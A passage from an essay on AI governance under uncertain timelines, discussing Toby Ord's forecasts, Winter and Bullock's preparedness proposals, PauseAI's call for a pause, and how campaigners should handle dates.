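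Campaigners risk losing credibility mostly by naming a year. Ord pointed out that when academics give a median date, most people take it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expected some of this in 2027, because many news outlets had reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. Its writers had meant it as an illustration, and by the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI had moved past 2027. The one-sentence statement on extinction contains no date, so nobody can say that its deadline has passed. Campaigners can avoid most of this risk by saying that AI might come soon, that it might not, and that preparation will take years in either case.

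### Plans that don't need a precise date

Winter and Bullock based their proposal on not knowing when transformative AI would arrive. They assumed a real possibility that it would come within ten years, but also "profound uncertainty" about what it will be able to do and how society should respond. They thought a technology this powerful would need some government oversight, and that building the capacity to provide it would take years. Their argument shares its first two steps with the case for acting at once, but that case also depends on people knowing which policies would help. Winter and Bullock thought nobody knew, so they concluded that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary.

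Winter and Bullock's recommendations include regular reports from developers to a federal agency, independent audits, wider protection for whistleblowers and a permanent, better-funded testing centre. They also wanted security standards to prevent the theft of models, and a reserve of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. Some rules could take effect automatically, like those Bengio and colleagues had proposed. Winter and Bullock rejected both a moratorium and a licensing system that approves only systems already proven safe.

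They called the strategy "radical" because they wanted governments to devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to it. They argued that even a policy with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth pursuing if the other 5% offered some improvement in how the most important invention in history turned out. This resembles the reasoning that Narayanan and Kapoor warned against, in which a huge stake makes any small probability seem decisive. The mistake would do less harm here, because a wasted budget is easier to accept than a needless ban. But political capital is scarce, as Shulman assumed in ranking requests, and a government can't devote unlimited amounts of it to one subject.

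Critics might also fear that a government with more power over AI will use it too soon or for bad purposes. Winter and Bullock took this seriously, citing a dispute in which the American government appeared to be using emergency powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They therefore left broader emergency powers off their list. Their answer is convincing for testing and whistleblower protection, which give officials information rather than control, but less so for rules that take effect automatically, since someone has to decide what triggers them.

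The leader of PauseAI US favours an indefinite pause, which is a much more demanding response to the same uncertainty. A pause works for a wide range of dates on which dangerous AI might arrive, including very early ones. It works less well if dangerous AI is many decades away, because the world would then give up the benefits of better AI for a long time and gain little safety.

Several people disagreed online with the PauseAI leader's advice to ignore most news about timelines, and thought campaigners still needed a rough date. Lobbyists in Washington should concentrate on the Trump administration and other Republicans if the most important decisions will come before January 2029, but contacts among Democrats may be just as valuable if those decisions will come in the 2030s. The date also affects whether the officials who make the decisions will remember anything campaigners told them in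 2025. A ten-year change in the median forecast would matter for these questions, though a one-year change would not.

Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it will take between three and 100 years. He compared a minister who hears this and picks the most convenient date to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they probably won't agree until the technology is almost there, and by then only crude, hurried measures will be available. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, he again said it was a common mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

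Ord concluded that society should divide its preparation between early and late dates. He thought governments, universities and civil society should do much more to prepare for AI that comes soon, when the world will be least ready. But he suspected that people already working on AI risk had focused too much on early dates and were neglecting work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding organisations, training students and rising through a government department. If transformative AI comes in 2035, different politicians will be in office, different companies may lead the field, and the public may have much stronger opinions about AI. Plans that depend on the people and companies of 2026 would then be much less useful.
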